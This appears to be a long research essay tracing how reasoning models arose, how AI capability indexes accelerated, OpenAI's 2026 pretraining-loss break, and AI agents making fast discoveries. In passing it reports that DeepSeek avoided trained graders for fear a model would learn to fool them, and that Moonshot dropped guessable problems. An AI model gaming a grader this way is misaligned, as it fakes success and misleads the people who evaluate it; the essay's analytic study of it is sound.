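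| Training a model on its own successful reasoning | STaR, from Stanford and Google | March 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning from tests of computer code | CodeRL, from Salesforce | July 2022 |
| Comparing each attempt with its group's average | DeepSeekMath | February 2024 |

STaR came closest to the finished method. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. The resulting model did about as well on a test of common-sense questions as a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. STaR discarded the failed attempts, which later methods also use for training.

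Every essential component had worked somewhere before, so reasoning models count as a recombination. DeepSeek reported that the long, self-correcting chains of thought appeared during training with a reward for correct answers, so even if they were new, they were a result of the combination, not an added component.

An outsider who knew all the component ideas in 2023 could easily have spent a year on the wrong combination. In May 2023 OpenAI reported that marking every step of a solution produced a better grader than marking only the final answer. Many outsiders then expected the next advance to rely on step-by-step marking, or on the kind of tree search that Go programs use. DeepSeek tried both and got neither to work well at scale.

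### From the first reports to two papers in January 2025

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q* that could solve some math problems at the level of schoolchildren. In July 2024, Reuters described an OpenAI reasoning project code-named Strawberry. Neither story explained the method or gave a benchmark score that outsiders could check.

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 in December. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. In two graphs in the launch post, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, for reinforcement learning in one and for answering in the other. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but it did not publish the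 algorithm and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had announced a math model a few days earlier, and Alibaba and Google followed before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, each with a paper describing the training.

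DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without worked solutions to copy, rewarding it only for correct answers and for keeping to a required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then retrained the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by an earlier version, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

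Moonshot also started from a small set of worked examples. It trained on images as well as text, let the chain of thought grow to 128,000 tokens, moved from easier to harder problems and penalized needless length. Because a model can earn rewards by guessing, Moonshot left out multiple-choice questions and dropped problems whose answers a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning.

The two methods share their main features. Both companies compared each attempt with the average of its group, so neither had to train a second network to estimate how well an attempt was going, and neither used tree search or step-by-step marking. But DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers to reasoning problems because it feared that a model would learn to fool a trained grader, whereas Moonshot trained a grader for math that reasoned before judging an answer, and found it 98.5% accurate in spot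 checks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% |
| o1, December 2024 | 79.2% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% | 96.2% |

DeepSeek reported the figures in the first four rows, and Moonshot reported those in the last. R1 and Kimi k1.5 differ by less than one problem out of 30 on the AIME, which is too little to rank them.

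Neither company could have copied the other's paper, since the two came out together, but both could draw on the same literature, including DeepSeek's description of the group average from February 2024. The similarity of their methods is good evidence that any capable group that knew what to aim for could have developed the recipe.

The January papers were independent discoveries relative to each other, but a fast reproduction of OpenAI's work on o1. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, named its two main elements and published graphs suggesting that more computation would keep helping, which let other laboratories avoid many approaches that would have failed. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek could not easily have copied the central method this way, because o1's reasoning was hidden and R1-Zero had no solutions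 to imitate, but the copying might have improved its base model.

OpenAI's public lead was short. R1 scored 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index four months after o1-mini had scored 136.6, though the full o1 was still ahead at 142.7. Epoch AI calculates that o1 led the index for a little over three months, compared with roughly a year for GPT-4. If the prototype of late 2023 was an early version of the same method, OpenAI may have been the only laboratory with that method for about a year before its public lead began.

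### How much capability sped up

Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take humans.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data up to September 2026, fits separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The ECI rises by 14 points a year on the reasoning line and by 6 on the other. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the slower rate, and it doubled in about seven months because the reasoning line is steeper.

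The step is hard to measure exactly. The 90% prediction intervals around the two lines overlap on that date, and the slower line depends heavily on GPT-4, which other models barely surpassed for a year. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, the best score without reasoning rose by 11 points. Measured against that pace, the step equals about five months of progress, and the slope hardly changed. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1.

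So part of the speedup may have begun without reasoning models, or at least before anyone sold models under that name. Epoch AI warns that reasoning models are hard to separate cleanly from others, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months. Some models on the slower trend line may have had heavier reinforcement learning without the other two.

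The change was more abrupt at OpenAI than across the industry. OpenAI's best score had risen by about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the GPT-4o of August 2024, and o1-mini added 7.6 points five weeks later. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken more than three years. GPT-4's score is uncertain, however. If its true score was at the bottom of its 90% interval, the earlier pace was faster, and the same gain would have taken a little over one year.

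The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five submissions. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, so it would have improved other skills more. If that is right, the acceleration was strongest where a computer can easily check answers and companies have directed their training, and it could be much weaker in other kinds of work. But the measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change, so we can't yet tell whether progress on this skill sped up.

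### Equal pretraining, unequal ability

Pretraining loss can separate what a model learned from reading text from what it gained afterwards, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used it this way in December 2026, after OpenAI published the loss of its models. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the figures that Kaplan compared. They use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and the last column adds Epoch AI's own scores.

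| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but they are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch AI's. GPT-4.5 had much larger pretraining and predicts text better than either, yet it scores well below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

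*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. This is very likely right, but comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI could also have improved other parts of its training after pretraining, and o3 uses far more computation on each answer. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so the comparison would not show a difference in how well the models predict other text. It does rule out better pretraining as the main cause. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes more broadly that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning.

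Anyone who watched only pretraining would have had almost no warning of reasoning models. Rules that depend on the amount of training computation can miss similar advances.

### One speedup at each of two laboratories

The industry's best score doesn't show the large differences between companies. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist compared the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, and found that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores showed no comparable change that year, but began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. On this reading, Anthropic's later acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year after OpenAI's.

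If so, a combination's basic method can spread faster than its full benefit. Competitors reproduced the method within months, but even a leading company took much longer to get the full benefit. One plausible reason is the time it takes to build training environments, which are tasks bundled with a way to check the result. Anthropic has thousands of them, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

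The scores for individual models fit this account imperfectly. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, only five months after o1-preview, and scored 7.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index than its predecessor, released four months earlier. Anthropic had already made this jump, so something else must have changed in late 2025, perhaps the scale of training.

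A rival explanation is that AI systems had begun to do much of Anthropic's research. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capability improved about twice as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR thinks a mix of causes may have started the speedup, but that AI automation is probably most of the reason it has lasted. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

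Cotra calculates how large a speedup the explanation requires. Progress comes from more computation as well as better methods, so doubling total progress means finding better methods two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because ideas also become harder to find, Cotra guesses that the required speedup in labour is now about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

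Some evidence from OpenAI points the other way. Grendel1209 noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that, in the data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July while experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so it should have seen a similar benefit. The objection is fair but not strong, because available chips limit the number of experiments, and AI help could improve the choice of experiments without increasing their number.

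Model size is another possible explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fitted well with a one-off step at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep. The choice of index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version has more programming and agent tasks and Epoch AI's has more tasks in advanced math, so a speedup in programming could show up mainly in Anthropic's.

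Late adoption of reasoning training explains why each company sped up only once, and this explanation does not rely on redacted evidence. It is also consistent with Epoch AI's reasoning line, which a single slope fits well from September 2024 to June 2026. But it cannot fully explain what happened in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early that year, and reinforcement learning does not affect that measure. AI assistance probably contributed at Anthropic too, but the public data cannot show how much.

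### A small step, a steeper slope and uneven warning

Across the industry, reasoning models look like a small jump in capability followed by faster progress. The jump was worth five to nine months of progress, well short of the two years that would overtake a safety test still being developed. One year after o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was about 12 points above the old one, or nearly two years of progress at the old rate, and most of that gap came from the faster progress after the jump.

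The amount of warning depended on who was looking:

| Sign | Who could read it | Time before o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Anyone who followed the research | 30 months |
| OpenAI's prototype | OpenAI's staff | At least 10 months |
| Reuters report on Q* | The public, without a method or a checkable score | Almost 10 months |
| DeepSeekMath | Anyone who followed the research | 7 months |
| Reuters report on Strawberry | The public, again without details | 2 months |

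The early signs were weak. STaR used a small model, and reinforcement learning raised DeepSeekMath's score on competition problems only from 46.8% to 51.7%. Even inside OpenAI, a prototype that could do school-level math was not impressive in late 2023, because GPT-4 already solved 92% of GSM8K. The prototype was informative only to people who could see how fast its results improved with more training. OpenAI's safety staff could have had that information ten months ahead if the researchers shared it with them, while outsiders had only rumours.

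Outsiders were in a much better position from September 2024. OpenAI's graphs indicated that performance would keep rising with more computation, and safety researchers had seven months to study o1-preview, a weaker model of the same kind, before o3 arrived. From January 2025 they could also run R1 on their own computers and read its full reasoning. Seven months was enough time to adapt existing tests, but not to build one that takes 18 months. Researchers had this time because OpenAI released an early version instead of waiting until it had o3.

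## The 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster than in the previous three years, a change that reinforcement learning cannot directly explain. OpenAI had kept the figures private until its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them on 22 November 2026.

### How to read log-perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should share this measure, partly so they could agree on limits to it. OpenAI tested the base models (models after pretraining only) on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

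Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The values of −ln *p* are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and their average is 0.66, whereas a perfect predictor would score 0.

The figures below for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 2026 model come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two are the ones Kaplan compared. The last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

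| Base model | Year | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

The differences are small per token, but they compound over a passage. For 100 tokens of code, the probability the 2026 model assigns to the correct text is about three million times GPT-4's.

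OpenAI was using this measure before the 2026 results, so it did not choose it to suit them. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how the GPT-4.5 team relied on loss on the company's own code, which was held out of training, because models had often seen public benchmark questions during training.

### A long flat stretch and a steep fall

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model with an even lower loss. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

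The ratio varies this much partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. If that slope were 0.030 instead of 0.022, the later one would be only 5.2 times as steep.

The earlier slope is also an average of a drop and a plateau. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Even GPT-5.5 only roughly matched the larger GPT-4.5. About four-fifths of the fall from GPT-4o's level to 0.76 came after GPT-5.5.

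The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reads the chart as confirming that pretraining has not plateaued (Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). He is right about pretraining as a method, but most of OpenAI's released models were on a plateau for nearly three years. Someone who saw only those years could easily have concluded that the method was close to its limit.

It is hard to tell whether the break is a jump or a change in slope. The two fitted lines meet in February 2026, so this fit could show only a change in slope. There are so few models since then that one or two large steps might describe the data just as well. In either case, nine months of progress at the new rate equals about 5.3 years at the old rate.

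### Why scaling laws would suggest a slowdown

Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for transformers. At that exponent, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 19% of the remaining loss above the floor that no model can get below, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Suppose the loss on OpenAI's code can't fall below 0.5, an invented figure. GPT-4o's loss is then 0.404 above that floor. Three successive tenfold increases in computation would lower the loss by 0.078, 0.063 and 0.051. If computation grew tenfold every year, progress would look slower each year even though nothing had gone wrong. Better methods act like extra computation on this curve, so steady improvement in methods would produce the same slowdown.

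A faster fall therefore requires a large increase in effective computation, which is the actual computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. How large depends heavily on the floor:

| Assumed floor | Effective computation needed to go from 0.904 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 times as much |
| 0.3 | 19 times |
| 0.5 | 114 times |
| 0.6 | about 1,000 times |

These figures are only a rough guide, since the exponent comes from tiny models trained on web text, but they help in judging the explanations. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods double in efficiency every eight months. At that rate, efficiency would grow about 13-fold in the two and a half years from GPT-4o to late 2026. OpenAI would then have needed eight or nine times as much actual computation to reach 0.76 if the floor is 0.5, and about 75 times as much if it is 0.6. Ordinary progress could therefore produce the whole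 fall for a fairly wide range of floors, but we would still need to explain why so much of it came in 2026.

### Ideas released from storage

The forum writer gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that the break occurred without any speedup in OpenAI's research. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before that. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used chips it already had for several larger training runs. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

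Research can pile up like this because a company does few large pretraining runs, each of which takes three to four months according to the outside estimates gw uses. A method discovered just after a run begins can't be used until the next one, or later if that one fails. A company can also use better methods to make a model of the same quality cheaper to run, so the loss stays flat while the methods improve.

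Suppose researchers improve training efficiency by 5% every month. If each month's model uses the latest methods, outsiders see a 5% gain each month. If no new pretraining run succeeds for two years, outsiders see no gain during that time, then a 3.2-fold gain in a single release. In both cases, the researchers' own small experiments show the same 5% monthly gain.

A company can accumulate chips as well as better methods between successful training runs. If it has made its methods three times as efficient and can use ten times as many chips as in its last successful run, the next run has 30 times the effective computation.

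Unlike the backlog of untested combinations in Weitzman's model of pairs, stored research has already passed small tests, so the company's staff can estimate what it will do. Their estimate may still be poor, because some methods overlap, others work better at a larger scale, and nobody has run all of them together in a frontier model.

Under the AI Impacts formula, a pure release from storage need not count as a jump, because it can simply return progress to the trend from before the stall. It would still be a problem for someone who had planned around the flat years. OpenAI's safety staff could have had up to two years' notice of the ingredients. The public had remarks such as Brockman's statement, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". Outsiders could not use that to forecast what the models would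 be able to do.

The evidence for gw's account is suggestive but limited. Brockman had an obvious interest in promoting the model, and gw treats the failed scale-ups as common knowledge instead of documenting each one. GPT-4.5 is a partial exception to those failures, because its larger pretraining did lower the loss in 2025. If stored ideas were the only cause, we would expect one large step followed by a return to slow progress, but OpenAI's loss kept falling over several models. gw's account therefore works only if the unused chips contributed as well as the stored research. The account allows for this, because the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were enough for at least one more large run.

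### Computation, a new method or AI researchers

Faster growth in computation could explain the break even if there was no backlog of ideas. 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛* that Brockman said Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips. The number of chips is not enough to work out the computation used, which also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run. Brockman also said that much of the computing power went to safety and alignment work. Astra came after GPT-5.3, so its training run cannot have started the improvement in loss, but it could be a large part of why the loss kept falling.

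If computation were the only cause of the break, the old relationship between loss and computation would still hold. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so outsiders cannot check whether it does.

A new training method would instead shift that relationship or make it steeper, as the transformer did. One candidate is using reasoning models to write better pretraining text, which would recombine two known techniques. But the published losses do not point to a particular method, and they cannot show whether the advance was a recombination or a new paradigm.

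AI-assisted research may also have sped up the arrival of good ideas at OpenAI, as METR thinks it probably has at Anthropic, but this explains later models better than the start of the break. METR's fit uses release dates, and the methods in a model released in February 2026 mostly date from 2025 or earlier. The tenfold growth in coding-agent use that Grendel1209 noted among OpenAI's researchers came after July 2026.

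A forecast by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also counts mildly against this explanation. He writes in the post that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica takes this to mean a burst of discoveries to which AI itself would contribute. If AI had already caused such a burst in early 2026, Pachocki would have had little reason to place it in the future.

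These causes can combine. Once a company fixes a failed training process, it can use its stored methods, its unused chips and whatever its AI agents have found since in the same run.

### Whether the measurement could mislead

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models may have trained on a larger share of code than older ones. In that case, part of the steep fall would come from the extra code in training, and the models' predictions of other text would have improved less.

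*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, provides a partial test of Ord's objection using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The test text covered web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the relationship between loss and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than the developers of those models did.

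Using OpenAI's own code adds another risk. AI now writes much of the code at leading companies. If the held-out sample contains code by recent OpenAI models, later models could predict it better simply because they were trained on similar output. This depends on when OpenAI collected the sample and who wrote the code.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also distort the comparison. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and a model averages a loss of 0.91 on them, for a total of 273. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 280 longer tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well will average 0.975. An uncorrected change could therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat years look flatter than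 they were. It would not create a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again that year.

OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, but every model is evaluated on the same text, so some of the random error cancels when we compare two models. The greater risk is that the sample covers only a few kinds of programming. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and he seems right that it exists, but the exact ratio of seven is much less certain.

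### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in ability

Anthropic published its loss curve in Kaplan's article on 4 December 2026, and METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR suggests that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so we cannot directly compare the levels or the sizes of the falls.

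This comparison gives gw's account some support, because a company that had no long stall should have less unused research to apply, and its curve should bend less. But a stall at OpenAI does not explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. More computation or help from AI agents could have affected both companies, and OpenAI's stall could have made its own break look sharper.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the METR Capability Index shows a break in early 2026, although we would expect test scores to rise faster if OpenAI's models suddenly became much better at predicting text. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation for this in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

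They hypothesize that models improve both when the base model gets better at predicting the next token, which the loss measures, and when the finished model gets better at using a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Models can write at length on both indexes, so better use of those tokens can raise scores while the loss barely changes, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's progress might have come mostly from long reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, while the overall rate stayed about the same.

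The open-weight data fit the idea that both matter. Ivanov found that among models whose base models had the same loss, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the overall trend of 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models.

But the size of OpenAI's break is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 8.8 points higher on the Epoch index. If lower loss had kept raising scores at that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 49 points a year from pretraining alone, more than three times the whole trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models. The total would exceed 14 even if long reasoning had stopped improving.

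One pair of models is a weak basis for an exchange rate, and GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o in more than its pretraining. But the mismatch is probably too large for these problems alone to explain. Gains from pretraining and from reasoning may overlap, so that a better base model adds less once a model already reasons well. Loss may also have fallen faster on OpenAI's code than on the kinds of text that matter for the benchmarks.

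METR's hypothesis also requires progress in long reasoning to have slowed just as pretraining sped up, by about the right amount to keep the index on its line. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reasoning to pretraining. A test that allows only very short answers could check the hypothesis, since models would have little room to reason. If METR is right, scores on that test should show a break in 2026 even though scores with unlimited reasoning do not.

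### Data that could separate the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts for later models | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored research | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog | Most of the new methods passed their first tests in 2024 or 2025 |
| More computation | The fall slows when computation grows more slowly | The losses lie on the old curve when plotted against computation |
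| A new method | The gain may keep growing with scale, and rivals speed up if they learn the method | Removing one component loses most of the improvement |
| AI-assisted research | The speedup lasts or grows, and appears at other companies with similar agents | Researchers find useful ideas more often than before |
| A measurement artefact | Other tests improve much less | The break shrinks when OpenAI measures loss per character on several kinds of new text |

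The most informative experiment would be to train a model with the new methods at the old scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new methods then look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company trains a model with the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it. The new methods are then 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale, and the rest of the 3.3-fold gain appeared only because the company also used more computation.

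OpenAI could apply this to the break by training a model with its 2026 methods but only as much computation as GPT-4o used. If the loss came out close to 0.76, better methods would be the main cause of the break. If it stayed close to 0.90, the main cause would be either more computation or methods that help only at large scale. Dates from the company's internal experiments could then show whether the methods were new or had been developed earlier and left unused. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the results of such comparisons, which would reveal much less to competitors than publishing the methods would.

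Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate since February 2026, OpenAI would get there from 0.76 in five to six months. If the backlog runs out and the earlier rate returns, it would take about three years.

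## AI agents that search for combinations

AI agents may have contributed to the faster progress at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. An agent can write code, run an experiment and decide what to try next with little human direction. In Weitzman's model, growth depends mainly on how many combinations people can afford to test, so cheap agents could ease that limit. They can test more combinations and also predict which ones are worth testing.

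### Predicting which combinations will work

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) treats AI mainly as a way to make such predictions. One example is a company whose software predicts which drug molecules are worth testing in a laboratory. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of a million molecules are useful. Testing 1,000 at random finds 0.1 useful molecules on average. If the software ranks all million and its top 1,000 include 20 useful ones, testing those 1,000 finds 200 times as many.

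Their model starts from *n*, the number of existing ideas that one researcher can reach. These ideas form *Z* = 2ⁿ possible combinations, and in each period the researcher makes

new discoveries = *β* × (*Z*^*θ* − 1) / *θ*

*β* is a constant. *θ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well discoveries keep pace with the number of combinations. It is low when useful combinations are hard to recognise or when researchers have already found most of them. Better search tools raise *n*, and better predictions raise *θ*. With *n* = 100 and *β* = 1, the formula gives these values:

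| *θ* | New discoveries per period |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 620 |
| 0.1 | 10,230 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 million |

When *θ* is zero, discoveries rise only in proportion to *n*, and the formula matches a standard model in which growth does not explode. With any fixed *θ* above zero, each additional idea within reach multiplies the number of discoveries. These discoveries join the stock of ideas, so growth eventually explodes.

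However, the formula ignores the resources needed for testing, and the results in the table depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured for AI research. A predictor also needs past results from similar cases. One that learned from small training runs would tend to reject methods that help only in large ones.

### Bolder or safer combinations

Researchers with good tools still have to choose between nearby combinations, which join similar ideas, and distant ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that make this choice. Distant combinations succeed less often but produce larger advances, and a successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces it. In the model, AI does some of the research tasks, which speeds up discovery at every distance but helps distant combinations proportionally more. Competitors also have AI, so each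 monopoly ends sooner.

Under some conditions, AI leads firms to attempt more distant combinations at low levels of automation, but to return to nearby ones once automation passes a threshold. Beyond that point, the threat of replacement outweighs the benefit of easier search.

A simpler race than theirs illustrates the pressure. Suppose a nearby project succeeds at a rate of 2 a year and brings a reward of 1, while a distant project succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year and brings a reward of 2.5. Neither brings any reward if a rival succeeds first. If rivals succeed at a rate of 1 a year, the expected reward is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 for the nearby project and 0.5/(0.5 + 1) × 2.5 = 0.83 for the distant one. Now suppose AI makes the nearby project twice as fast and the distant one 2.5 times as fast, but also attracts so many competitors that rivals succeed at a rate of 12 a year. The expected reward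 falls to 0.25 for the nearby project and 0.24 for the distant one.

In the full model, knowledge can keep growing faster even as firms choose safer projects, because innovations come more often. Growth can also slow if firms shift to nearby combinations quickly enough. If this model describes AI companies, competition would lead them to direct their agents towards frequent small steps and away from the combinations most likely to produce a jump.

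That result is theoretical, and other models give the opposite order. In two papers by Joshua Gans that Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, weak AI favors incremental research, and only very capable AI leads scientists towards novel work. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite mixed data. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. But after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure had been unknown.

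### Two fast discoveries with disputed credit

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that speeds in a fluid can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. This settles one of the seven Millennium Prize problems set by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of agent time, roughly what 440 people would work in a year.

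The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had unpublished work on the problem, and Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that speeds can become infinite with no outside force.

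The other case comes from biology. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. A month later, nobody knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

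The public record is not enough to show that either case was an independent multiple discovery. The two Navier–Stokes proofs establish different results, so at most the method was discovered twice. If the companies' denials are accurate, they rule out the most direct routes for a leak, but a hint can be enough, as o1 was for DeepSeek and Moonshot. A mathematician who hears that a particular approach to Navier–Stokes looks promising can skip most of the search.

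Both cases are therefore good evidence that agents search quickly once someone has chosen a target, but weaker evidence about how long it takes to choose one. Neither company has said how many similar searches failed.

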